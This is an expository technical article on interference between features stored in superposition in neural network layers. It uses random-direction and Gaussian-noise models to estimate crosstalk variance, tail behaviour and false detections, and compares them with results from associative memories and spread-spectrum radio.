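# Random-matrix and Gaussian-noise models of interference between features in superposition

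## What is crosstalk between features that share dimensions?

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of m numbers, called its activation vector. Interpretability researchers often treat this vector as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French or whether a word refers to a particular person, and it has a numerical strength that is zero on most inputs. Each feature has a direction in the m-dimensional space, and an active feature adds that direction, scaled by its strength, to the activation vector. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so if a layer has more features than dimensions, some of their directions overlap. This arrangement is called superposition. It causes crosstalk, which means that a measurement of one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction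 overlaps with it.

In a large layer, the crosstalk on one feature is the sum of many small contributions. Some theoretical work treats this sum as random noise and uses random matrices (large tables of random numbers with predictable overall statistics) to estimate the noise's strength and how it grows as more features share the layer.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that features correspond to directions. Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model, provide some evidence for it. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". The case for superposition starts from the fact that a language model has more things to represent than it has dimensions. As Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, it has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words or pieces of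 words) in at most a few thousand dimensions. It also has to represent abstract concepts in those dimensions.

Features can share dimensions workably because they are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero on any given input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), on which most of the later theory builds, gives the example that most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. A feature that is rarely active rarely disturbs the others. High-dimensional geometry also helps, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another can grow exponentially with the dimension.

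The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as arbitrary functions of the input or as properties that a human can understand, but leaned towards defining them as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The calculations below work with any of these definitions because they use only each feature's value and direction.

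### Signal and crosstalk

Let n be the number of features, xⱼ the value of feature j on some input, and wⱼ its direction, a vector of length 1. The activation is

h = Σⱼ xⱼwⱼ.

The simplest way to read feature i back is to project h onto the feature's own direction. Since wᵢ·wᵢ = 1, the result splits in two:

wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ.

The term xᵢ is the signal and the sum is the crosstalk. Each inner product wᵢ·wⱼ is an overlap, equal to the cosine of the angle between the two directions. An overlap distorts the readout only when feature j is active, and it can raise or lower the readout. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adds a third term for the part of the activation that the features do not account for. The basic theory sets that term to zero.

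Many researchers call crosstalk "interference." The problem was known in other fields before it was applied to features. *Randomly Spread CDMA* studies radio-style systems in which many users transmit over one band at the same time. Each user has a random signature vector, and "multiple-access interference" arises because the signatures are not perpendicular. The word "cross-talk" is standard in the theory of Hopfield networks, a 1982 model of memory in which the stored patterns disturb one another's recall.

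The load, n/m, is the number of features per dimension and measures how crowded a layer is. The Gram matrix G is the n-by-n matrix of inner products between feature directions, with ones on the diagonal and overlaps everywhere else. Projecting h onto every feature direction gives the vector Gx, so the error across all features is (G − I)x, where I is the identity matrix. This error is zero for every input only if G = I. But G has rank at most m, because the feature directions are vectors in m dimensions, while I has rank n. When the load exceeds 1, some overlap is therefore unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives the smallest mean squared overlap that n directions can have in m dimensions.

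A tied readout projects onto the feature's own direction. An untied readout uses another vector vᵢ, chosen to suit all the feature directions together. The signal becomes (vᵢ·wᵢ)xᵢ and the crosstalk depends on the products vᵢ·wⱼ, so a good choice of vᵢ can lower the error without moving any feature direction. A threshold readout adds a negative bias to the tied readout and applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. This discards small readings on the assumption that they are crosstalk.

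### Three features in a plane

The smallest arrangement that shows all of this has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Every pair has overlap −½, and the load is 1.5. The table shows three inputs after a tied readout and then after a ReLU with no bias.

| Feature values | Activation h | Tied readouts | After the ReLU |
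|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, √3/2) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only feature 1 is active, its readout is exact. The other two readouts are pure crosstalk, and the ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative. Recovery is therefore perfect for any positive value of the active feature.

With features 1 and 2 active, each subtracts half a unit from the other's readout. After the ReLU, only the correct two features are nonzero, but they have half their true values. With all three active, each readout has a signal of 1 and crosstalk of −1, which sum to zero. The activation h is then the zero vector, the same as for an input with no active features. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can tell those two inputs apart. Adding the same amount to all three values never changes h, so the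 layer stores only the differences between them.

How often these failures occur depends on sparsity. If each of the three features is active independently with probability p, the probability that two or more are active is roughly 3p² when p is small. At p = 0.01, that is about 3 inputs in 10,000, while exactly one feature is active on about 3 in 100.

The triangle also shows why crosstalk means little unless it is compared with the signal. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) shrink one of the three readout vectors by a factor of 10 and the other two by a factor of 20. The largest crosstalk coefficient falls from ½ to 1/20, but the signals shrink too, and rescaling each readout to restore its full signal brings the coefficient back to ½. A tied readout of unit-length directions avoids this problem because its signal is always exactly xᵢ.

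### The toy autoencoder

The triangle arrangement was chosen by hand. To find out which arrangements training produces, Elhage and colleagues built a very small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer. Most later work analyses this model or a close variant.

The inputs are synthetic, so the true features are known. Each value xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and say that an exponential or a power law would be just as natural. The model has one m-by-n matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, and a bias bᵢ for each feature. It computes

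h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs, where the weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The output layer reuses W, so the readout is tied and it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. The model includes a ReLU because a real network would apply some such function when it used the features. The bias lets the model output the average value of a feature it does not represent. When the bias is negative, it also turns the output into a threshold readout that discards small amounts of noise.

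The columns of W can have any length, unlike the directions in the formulas above, so the signal is ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ. The model represents feature i when ‖wᵢ‖ is near 1 and drops it when ‖wᵢ‖ is near 0.

Without the ReLU, this model never uses superposition. Adapting earlier results on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues show that its loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second grows with each squared overlap between them. In the linear model, once no perpendicular directions are left, the increase in the second sum always cancels the decrease in the first, so the model does best by representing only the m most important features.

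The ReLU changes this tradeoff because some crosstalk on inactive features no longer adds to the loss. Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

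Later models keep the outline of this design but change parts of it. Liu and colleagues let some features occur more often than others. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) unties the readout by giving the encoder and decoder separate matrices. None of these models predicts text or has the other layers of a language model, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

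### Why begin with random directions?

One can list every overlap between three features, but 10,000 features form almost fifty million pairs, and nobody has a complete list of a trained language model's features, let alone their directions. Random placement avoids the need to know each overlap by assuming that the directions are drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in m dimensions, as in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026). To generate a direction, one draws m independent normal random numbers and divides the resulting vector by its length. The directions are drawn once and stay fixed while the inputs vary.

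This makes it possible to calculate the crosstalk sum. Every direction on the sphere is equally likely, so an overlap is as likely to be positive as negative, and its distribution depends only on m. For a given feature i, the overlaps with the other features are independent of one another, so their variances add.

Physicists took the same approach to Hopfield networks. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) assumes random stored patterns to estimate the size of the crosstalk term. In *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, Dehghani (2026) derives that with p random patterns in a network of N neurons, the crosstalk on each neuron has a variance of about p/N. Dehghani also warns that this estimate treats the crosstalk terms as too independent, because a Hopfield network feeds its own errors back into the next step of recall. A single readout from a layer has no such feedback,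 so the estimate is more reliable here than in a Hopfield network.

Crosstalk is fully determined once the directions and the input are given. Cowsik and colleagues treat it as noise because of the limits of the decoder. The output for feature i receives only the sum of signal and crosstalk and has no other information with which to separate them, so the crosstalk, though deterministic, affects it just as noise would. A decoder that used the whole of h, all the feature directions and the sparsity of the features could often do much better. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, covers such decoders.

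Random placement is also a baseline for judging trained networks. Borobia and colleagues find that random directions score close to the theoretical minimum on their measure of crosstalk, which uses an untied readout. They therefore object to the habit of reading low crosstalk in a trained network as a sign that training has found an efficient arrangement, and argue that any such claim needs a comparison with a random arrangement of the same size. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic features, makes the similar point that, at the widths of practical networks, the largest overlaps are essentially the same in a random placement as in the best possible one.

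The noise model's most doubtful assumption is that features are unrelated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) accept the model for sparse, weakly correlated features. But in their models of real text, "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together and have similar directions, so crosstalk from one helps reconstruct the other.

The main remaining questions are how large the readout error is when the directions are random and how much training reduces it.

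The running example has n = 10,000 features in m = 1,000 dimensions, a load of 10. Each feature is active with probability 1/200, independently of the others, so the number of active features averages k = 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. An active feature's value is uniform between 0 and 2, so it averages 1 and its square averages 4/3. Apart from the fixed width, these settings come from *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), which trained the toy autoencoder on such data at a range of widths and gave all features equal importance. Every readout in the example contains about 50 crosstalk terms. For the roughly 50 active features, these terms are added to a signal that averages 1. The readouts of the other 9,950 or so features consist of crosstalk alone.

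## How much noise do random overlaps add to one readout?

In the running example, a readout has roughly 50 crosstalk terms, each an overlap multiplied by the value of an active feature. When features are placed randomly, the typical size of the sum of these terms follows from the distribution of a single overlap.

### The size of one overlap

Rotating the space does not change the overlap between two random directions, so we can rotate it until the first direction is (1, 0, …, 0). The overlap is then the first coordinate of the second direction, which has mean 0 because both signs are equally likely. The squares of the m coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the average squared overlap is 1/m. This is also the variance, because the mean is 0.

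In 1,000 dimensions the standard deviation of an overlap is therefore about 0.032. Two directions with that overlap are 1.8 degrees away from perpendicular.

The same rotation gives the full distribution. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) uses it to show that the squared overlap follows a Beta(1/2, (m−1)/2) distribution, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Its mean is 1/m and its variance is 2(m−1)/(m²(m+2)), which is close to 2/m² when m is large. The overlap ρ itself has a density proportional to

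(1 − ρ²)^((m−3)/2).

When m is large, almost all of the probability lies at small ρ, where this expression is close to exp(−mρ²/2), the shape of a normal distribution with variance 1/m. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, plotted the distribution of the suitably rescaled angle between two random directions and found it very close to normal from five dimensions up. In 1,000 dimensions, about one overlap in 650 is larger than 0.1 in absolute value, so a feature in the running example has about 15 such overlaps with the other 9,999.

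### Adding the overlaps

Suppose that k features other than feature i are active. Write ρⱼ for the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ and vⱼ for the value of active feature j. The crosstalk on feature i is C = Σⱼ ρⱼvⱼ, and its square is

C² = Σⱼ ρⱼ²vⱼ² + Σⱼ≠ₗ ρⱼρₗvⱼvₗ.

Now average over draws of the directions. In the first sum, each ρⱼ² averages 1/m. The second sum contains the cross terms, which pair the overlaps of two different active features. For a given wᵢ, the overlap ρⱼ depends only on wⱼ, and ρₗ depends only on wₗ. The two are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, which is zero. Only the first sum is left, and

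Var(C) = k E[v²]/m,

where E[v²] is the average squared value of an active feature.

The argument requires only that the overlaps in a single readout be independent. Cai and colleagues note that across a whole layer, any two overlaps are independent but the full set is not. For example, if direction 1 is almost parallel to both direction 2 and direction 3, then directions 2 and 3 must be close to each other.

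The standard deviation of the crosstalk grows as √k because the terms have random signs and partly cancel. If 50 active features all had the value 1 and an overlap of +0.032, the crosstalk would be 1.6. If the signs of the overlaps are random instead, its standard deviation is 0.22.

The formula also follows from geometry. The crosstalk is the projection of the rest of the activation, Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ, onto wᵢ, and these two vectors are independent. According to *Memory vectors for similarity search in high-dimensional spaces* (2014), a paper on image retrieval, the inner product of a random unit vector and a fixed vector has a variance equal to the fixed vector's squared length divided by the dimension. The squared length of the rest of the activation averages k E[v²], because the active directions are nearly perpendicular. Dividing by the dimension m gives a crosstalk variance of k E[v²]/m.

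In the running example, the noise has a variance of 50 × (4/3)/1,000, or about 0.067, and a standard deviation of about 0.26. This is about a quarter of the average signal of an active feature. About 13% of active features have signals smaller than one standard deviation of the noise.

The formula contains the average squared value, which is the square of the mean plus the variance. In the example these are 1 and 1/3, so the spread in the values accounts for a quarter of the noise variance. If every active feature had a value of exactly 1, the noise variance would be 0.05.

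Guo and colleagues checked the formula in a version of the toy autoencoder that kept its random starting directions. Training adjusted only one length and one bias, both shared by all features. The crosstalk in this model had the predicted variance.

An active feature can receive slightly fewer crosstalk terms than an inactive one. Vompa fixes the total number of active features at k, so an inactive feature receives crosstalk from all k of them and an active one from only the other k − 1. At k = 50, this makes the standard deviation of the crosstalk 1% lower for an active feature. In the running example, features become active independently, so the expected number of other active features is the same whether or not the feature being read is active.

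### Changing k, m and n

The table changes the running example in one respect at a time.

| Setting | n | m | k | Load | Noise variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.067 | 0.26 |
| Four times as many active features | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Four times as many dimensions | 10,000 | 4,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.017 | 0.13 |
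| Ten times as many features, same k | 100,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 0.067 | 0.26 |
| Ten times as many features, same firing probability | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Quadrupling k doubles the standard deviation, and quadrupling m halves it. The total number of features has no effect if k stays the same, because only active features contribute to the crosstalk. A layer could store 100,000 features with no more noise per readout than 10,000 if each feature were active a tenth as often.

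If the firing probability p stays the same instead, k is pn and the variance becomes

Var(C) = p E[v²] × n/m.

The noise variance is now proportional to the load. In the running example p E[v²] is 1/150, so the standard deviation of the noise would equal the average signal at a load of 150. Adding features as common as the existing ones therefore raises the noise, while adding many very rare ones may hardly change it.

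Even at fixed k, the number of features matters to someone who wants every readout to be accurate at once, since each additional feature is another readout that could go wrong. The effect is small. For active values no larger than 1, Vompa proves that a width of

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

is enough to keep the crosstalk on all n features below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Applied to the running example with exactly 50 active features, this bound gives a width of about 5,800 for keeping every error below 1 with 99% probability. With 100,000 features and the same k, it gives about 6,700. The bound is conservative, so smaller widths may also work.

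### Redrawn directions and frozen directions

The formula k E[v²]/m comes from averaging over random draws of the directions. A trained network has only one set of directions, so the overlaps are constants, and the randomness comes from which features are active in each input and how strongly.

Let xⱼ be the value of feature j on a random input, including the inputs on which it is zero. If the features are independent and have the same distribution, the crosstalk on feature i has

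mean = p E[v] Σⱼ≠ᵢ ρⱼ,

variance = Var(x) Σⱼ≠ᵢ ρⱼ², with Var(x) = p E[v²] − p² E[v]².

Shi and colleagues give a general formula for the expected squared error of a linear readout with fixed directions, assuming the features average zero. If the readout is tied and the directions have unit length, the formula reduces to the sum of these variances over all features.

The cross terms also vanish from the variance when the directions are frozen, but only because the features are independent. The products ρⱼρₗ are then fixed numbers, so they don't average to zero as they do when the directions are redrawn and the overlaps are independent. If features tend to occur together, the frozen variance can therefore differ from the formula even if the directions are random.

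For independent features, the two kinds of averaging give almost the same answer. In the running example, the sum of squared overlaps in the frozen variance has 9,999 terms, each averaging 1/1,000, so it should be close to 10. The standard deviation of one squared overlap is about √2 times its mean, but summing n independent terms reduces the relative spread by a factor of √n. A feature's noise variance therefore typically differs from the average by a fraction of √(2/n), which is 1.4% for 10,000 features. Even the noisiest feature in the layer should be only 5% to 6% above the average.

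The average over the whole layer varies much less. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, a study of the directions that image encoders assign to a batch of images, Das and Chaudhari (2026) calculate that the average squared overlap among n random directions in m dimensions has an expected value of 1/m and a standard deviation of about 2/(mn). With 10,000 features, the average therefore varies by about 0.02% from draw to draw. The full set of overlaps is similarly predictable. Cai and colleagues prove that the rescaled angles within a single draw approach a normal distribution as the number of directions and the dimension grow. In their simulations, 50 directions in 30 dimensions already gave a good match.

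Trained directions are not random draws, so these calculations may not apply to them. But Cowsik and colleagues measured the noise variance in trained toy autoencoders and found that it differed less between features as the number of features grew. In models with 8,192 features, all with the same firing probability, the variances were nearly identical.

The noise varies much more between inputs than between features. If we fix the input and redraw the feature directions, the crosstalk variance is Σⱼ vⱼ²/m, which is larger when more features are active or their values are higher. In the running example, the standard deviation of this variance across inputs is about 19% of its mean.

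A single input can produce far more crosstalk than average. Take the 50 features whose directions have the largest positive overlaps with the direction of a given feature i. In the running example these overlaps average about 0.09, so if exactly those 50 features were active with a value of 1 each, the crosstalk on feature i would be about 4.6, or almost 18 standard deviations. With independent features such an input practically never occurs, but a guarantee that covers every possible input has to allow for it. Vompa contrasts the width needed to handle one set of active features with the width needed to handle every set. For any one set of k active features, a width proportional to k log n is enough to keep errors small with high probability over the random choice of directions. A single linear readout that must work for every set of k features needs a width that grows almost as k².

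### The constant offset

Crosstalk averages zero over random draws of the directions, but generally not over inputs once the directions are fixed. In the running example, feature values are never negative and each averages p E[v] = 0.005 over all inputs, so feature i receives an average crosstalk of 0.005 times the sum of its overlaps. That sum has 9,999 terms with random signs, and its standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. The resulting offset is typically about 0.016 in size, positive for about half of the features and negative for the rest.

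This offset explains the small difference between the two variances. The variance is 0.0667 with redrawn directions and averages 0.0664 with frozen directions. The difference of 0.0003 is the average squared offset.

A bias can remove the offset because it is the same on every input. Adding the constant −p E[v] Σⱼ≠ᵢ ρⱼ to the readout turns it into

xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ρⱼ(xⱼ − p E[v]).

Each of the other features now contributes only its deviation from its own average, so the crosstalk has a mean of zero. Prieto and colleagues show that this bias is the best possible one for a tied linear autoencoder. The remaining crosstalk changes from input to input, so a bias cannot remove it. A single bias chosen before the directions are drawn would not help, because the offset is equally likely to be positive or negative.

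Cowsik et al. and Guo et al. assume zero-mean noise and let the bias cancel any offset. A threshold readout generally needs a more negative bias than this cancellation requires.

The offset is negligible here because the features are sparse. It makes up a fraction p E[v]²/E[v²] of the average squared crosstalk, or 0.4% in the running example. If each feature were active on half of all inputs, with the same distribution of active values, the offset would make up 37.5%, and leaving out the bias would be a serious mistake.

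Training can make the offset more uniform. When Guo and colleagues trained the directions while keeping their lengths equal, the average overlap reached −1/(n − 1), the lowest possible value. This happens only when the feature directions sum to the zero vector, which makes each feature's overlaps with the others add up to −1. In the running example, every feature would then have the same offset of −0.005.

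## When is the noise Gaussian, and when is it not?

The variance gives the typical size of the crosstalk but not how often it is unusually large. If the crosstalk is Gaussian, its mean and variance determine its whole distribution, including the chance that an inactive feature's readout rises high enough to look active. With a non-Gaussian distribution of the same variance, that chance can be ten times higher or lower.

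### The central limit theorem with rare terms

With fixed directions, the crosstalk on one feature is the sum of its overlaps ρⱼ multiplied by the feature values xⱼ. The central limit theorem implies that a sum of many independent random terms is close to normal, provided that no few terms dominate it. The Lyapunov ratio measures how far a few overlaps dominate:

Σ|ρⱼ|³ / (Σρⱼ²)^(3/2).

Cubing gives extra weight to the largest overlaps. If s overlaps have the same size and the rest are zero, the ratio is 1/√s, so it is 1 for a single overlap and 0.01 for 10,000. For random directions it is about 1.6/√n, or 0.016 in the running example. If the firing probability stays fixed and the ratio tends to 0 as n grows, the distribution of the crosstalk approaches a normal distribution. Cowsik and colleagues used the ratio this way and found that it falls towards 0 as trained toy autoencoders grow.

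The ratio contains only the overlaps, so it does not reflect sparsity. On a typical input, all but about 50 of the 9,999 terms in the running example are zero. The general form of Lyapunov's condition uses the third moments of the whole terms ρⱼxⱼ. When the firing probability p is small, this multiplies the ratio by

E[v³] / (√p E[v²]^(3/2)).

For random directions, the product of 1/√n and 1/√p is 1/√k, because k = pn. The full ratio is about 2.1/√k for values uniform on [0, 2]. In the running example it is 0.29, much larger than the ratio of 0.016 for the overlaps. Raising the total number of features n to 100,000 while keeping k at 50 would lower the ratio for the overlaps to 0.005 but leave the full ratio at 0.29, so the effective number of terms is k, not n. Cowsik and colleagues hold p fixed as n grows, so k grows too and both ratios tend to 0.

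By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the probability that the crosstalk lies below any given level differs from the normal value by at most about 0.56 times the full ratio, or 0.16 here. The real difference is much smaller, but the bound is too loose to be useful for events that happen a few percent of the time, so their probabilities require a direct calculation.

### How heavy are the tails?

Excess kurtosis is the usual measure of how often a distribution produces extreme values. For crosstalk C with mean zero, it is E[C⁴]/E[C²]² − 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and positive for one with heavier tails.

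Suppose we fix an input and redraw the feature directions at random. Each overlap is close to normal, so the crosstalk is close to normal even if only one or two features are active. Its variance, V = Σⱼvⱼ²/m, depends on the input, so the crosstalk over all inputs is a mixture of normal distributions with different widths.

The fourth moment of a normal variable is three times the square of its variance. Averaging over inputs therefore gives E[C²] = E[V] and E[C⁴] = 3E[V²], and

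excess kurtosis = 3 Var(V)/E[V]².

V varies because active features have different values and because the number of active features, K, changes. If the values are independent of one another and of K, the two effects add:

Var(V)/E[V]² = (E[v⁴]/E[v²]² − 1)/k + Var(K)/k².

When many rare features fire independently, K has approximately a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean k. The formula then simplifies to

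excess kurtosis ≈ 3E[v⁴]/(k E[v²]²).

In the running example E[v⁴] is 3.2 and E[v²]² is 16/9, so the excess kurtosis is 5.4/k, or about 0.11. Slightly more than half of it comes from the varying number of active features, and the rest comes from the spread in their values. If every input had exactly 50 active features, all with a value of 1, the excess kurtosis would be almost 0.

Freezing the directions makes the noise on each feature only slightly asymmetric. In the running example, the skewness, which measures asymmetry and is 0 for a normal distribution, is typically about 0.007 in size.

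At k = 1, the distribution is far from normal, with an excess kurtosis of 5.4. On 37% of inputs, no feature is active and the crosstalk is exactly 0, so the distribution has a spike there. All of the variance comes from the other inputs, which gives the distribution heavy shoulders on both sides of the spike. About 2% of crosstalk values lie more than three standard deviations from 0, compared with 0.27% for normal noise. The spike shrinks quickly as k grows, and at k = 10 only one input in 22,000 has no active features.

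Raising k makes the noise more normal only if the relative spread of K shrinks. This happens when features are independent, because the standard deviation of K is then √k. But some inputs may have more content than others and so activate more features. If the standard deviation of K is always 60% of its mean, the excess kurtosis of the noise never falls below 3 × 0.36, or about 1.1, however many features are active.

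Guo and colleagues examined the noise distribution in toy autoencoders with 10,000 features, of which 10 were active on average. They describe the noise from random directions in 1,000 dimensions as "highly Gaussian". For trained directions, they reconstructed the noise by drawing 10 overlaps from the trained model, multiplying each by a random feature value and adding the results. This noise was close to normal when m was much smaller than n, but at larger m it was skewed, with a lighter positive tail than a normal distribution of the same variance.

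Guo and colleagues attribute the skew to the threshold readout. When a feature is inactive, noise adds to the loss only if it is positive and large enough to overcome the bias. Once the variance is as small as possible, training can lower the loss further only by changing the shape of the noise. The normal approximation therefore slightly overestimates the loss of trained models. When they used the reconstructed noise instead, their predictions matched the trained loss.

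### False detections

Suppose we count a feature as active whenever its tied readout exceeds 0.5, which is half the average signal and not necessarily the best cut-off. In the running example, about 37 of the 50 active features pass. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.26 exceeds 0.5 only 2.6% of the time, but there are 9,950 inactive features, so about 263 of them also pass, or about seven false detections for every correct one.

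The table shows how the average number of false detections per input depends on the shape of the noise.

| Noise on inactive features | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with the average variance | 263 | 0.5 |
| Random directions, independent features | 267 | 1.0 |
| Random directions, 20 active features on half of the inputs and 80 on the other half | 320 | 6 |
| Independent features, each with one close neighbour at an overlap of 0.5 | 290 | 6 |

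The noise has the same variance in the first three rows. For independent features, the normal approximation is off by less than 2% at a cut-off of 0.5. Slightly heavy tails raise the count of false detections only beyond about 1.7 standard deviations, and 0.5 is not far past that point. At a cut-off of 1, which is 3.9 standard deviations out, the approximation accounts for only half of the false detections. At 1.5 it would be too low by a factor of about 16.

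Even at 0.5, the number of false detections on a single input can be far from the average. An input with 36 active features, two standard deviations below the mean of 50, has about 115 false detections, and one with 64, two standard deviations above it, has about 430.

If half of the inputs have 20 active features and half have 80, the average is still 50 and the variance of the noise is unchanged. But at a cut-off of 1, false detections are about eleven times as common as the normal approximation predicts. Nearly all of them occur on the inputs with 80 active features, which have about 12 false detections each.

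The close neighbours violate the condition that no small group of terms dominates. Each feature's neighbour is active on only one input in 200 and adds 2.5% to the noise variance. But when it is active, it can add as much as 1 to the readout by itself, and at a cut-off of 1 it causes most of the false detections. The Lyapunov ratio for the overlaps rises only from 0.016 to 0.019, so it barely reflects this problem.

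Guo and colleagues tested how variation in K, the number of active features, affects the training loss. They kept the mean of K at 20 and raised its variance from 0 to as much as 200, compared with about 20 for independent features. In models wide enough to represent every feature, the loss rose roughly in proportion to this variance at first, then slightly nonlinearly. They had predicted the initial increase by treating the noise as Gaussian for each value of K and averaging over K.

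### Tests in random-vector memories

Similar calculations appear in earlier work on memories that store several items by adding their vectors. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) describes a memory for pairs of items, each item represented by a random vector. Circular convolution combines the two vectors of a pair into one of the same length, and the memory is the sum of these combined vectors. Using one item as a cue retrieves a noisy copy of its partner, and a separate memory of all known items then finds the closest match.

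Plate shows that the noise in each coordinate of the retrieved vector approaches a normal distribution as the vectors get longer. He considers the approximation good for vectors with as few as 16 elements, and typical systems use hundreds or thousands. The approximation works even if the memory holds a single pair, because each noise term sums many products of coordinates. In Plate's example, vectors with 512 elements can comfortably store three pairs drawn from 1,024 possible items, well enough to recognise the items but not to reconstruct their vectors accurately.

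*A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) compares the normal approximation with simulated recall. The network stores a sequence of M symbols from an alphabet of D symbols in a single vector of N numbers. Each symbol has a random code vector. At every step, the network applies a fixed orthogonal transformation, such as a reordering of the coordinates, to the stored vector and then adds the next code vector. The same symbol therefore has a different, nearly unrelated vector at each position.

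To recall a position, the network projects the memory onto the vectors of all D candidates and picks the largest result. This is a tied readout followed by a choice of the maximum. The correct symbol has a signal of 1, and the noise has a variance of M/N, which is the formula k E[v²]/m with every value equal to 1. If the noise is normal, the probability of a correct choice is

∫ φ(h) Φ(h + s)^(D−1) dh, with s = √(N/M),

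where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The integral averages over the noise on the correct symbol, and the power of Φ is the chance that all D − 1 wrong symbols score lower. With 27 symbols and 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives an accuracy of about 98% for a sequence of 50 and about 59% for a sequence of 200.

Frady and colleagues simulated recall with 27 symbols (the letters and a space) at several values of N, and with alphabets of different sizes at N = 2,000. They tried code vectors whose entries were ±1, normally distributed, or complex with random phases. The predicted accuracy matched the simulations in each case. For long sequences, the predicted accuracy depends only on s and D, not on the distribution of the entries.

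They also tested sequences in which each position had a 10% chance of being empty. The network output a symbol only if some readout exceeded a threshold. The rates of correct recall and correct rejection matched the theory at different thresholds.

These results support the normal approximation under favourable conditions, where every stored symbol had the same strength and the number of symbols was fixed or nearly so. With 10% of positions empty, the relative variance of that number is a tenth of what it would be for rare independent features. Under these conditions the mixture formula gives an excess kurtosis close to 0, so the simulations could not have revealed the heavier tails that appear when K or the feature values vary widely.

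Picking the largest readout is also an easier task than detecting features, because the network knows that a position holds at most one symbol. A formula that Plate published in 2003 is closer to feature detection. It gives the probability that all M stored items exceed a cut-off while all D − M others stay below it:

P(stored item above cut-off)^M × P(other item below cut-off)^(D−M).

Frady and colleagues found that this formula underestimates the accuracy of their network. The formula counts a recall as wrong if any other item passes the cut-off, even when the correct item scores higher. Plate derived from the formula that fewer than 8M ln(D/ε) dimensions are enough to keep the probability of any error below ε. For M = 50 stored items out of D = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 5,500 dimensions, close to the 5,800 from Vompa's guarantee, which does not assume normal noise.

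The theory of Frady and colleagues fails when the stored vectors are no longer independent. This happens in long sequences because repeating the same transformation eventually brings the vectors back to earlier positions, so vectors that should be unrelated begin to coincide. Frady and colleagues note that their formula is therefore too optimistic about recall from sequences much longer than N in which most positions are empty.

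### Tests in radio

Engineers have studied the same approximation in radio systems where users with random signatures share one band. The receiver projects the combined signal onto one user's signature to recover that user's bits. A bit is wrong when noise and interference together outweigh the signal, so the error rate depends on the tail of their sum's distribution.

In *Error Probabilities for Binary Direct-Sequence Spread-Spectrum Communications with Random Signature Sequences*, Lehnert and Pursley (1987) calculated the error rate without assuming that the interference is normally distributed. They derived the characteristic function of the receiver's output, which determines its whole distribution, and used it to obtain upper and lower bounds on the error rate that can be made as tight as desired. They then compared these bounds with the normal approximation for different signature lengths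 and numbers of interfering transmitters.

Morrow's doctoral thesis on packet radio, *Bit-to-bit error dependence*, studies a system in which users do not synchronise their transmissions, so their signals reach the receiver with random delays and phases. The standard approximation treats the interference as Gaussian with its average variance. This is accurate when many users transmit at once, but with fewer users the true error rate can be several orders of magnitude higher than the approximation predicts. If the delays and phases are fixed, the approximation is quite accurate for any number of users.

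The cause is the same as for crosstalk between features. The interference is close to normal for any one set of delays and phases, but its variance differs between sets. Morrow's "Improved Gaussian Approximation" finds the distribution of this variance, calculates the error rate for each value assuming normal interference, and averages the results. Averaging over V in the same way gives the counts for random directions in the table of false detections.

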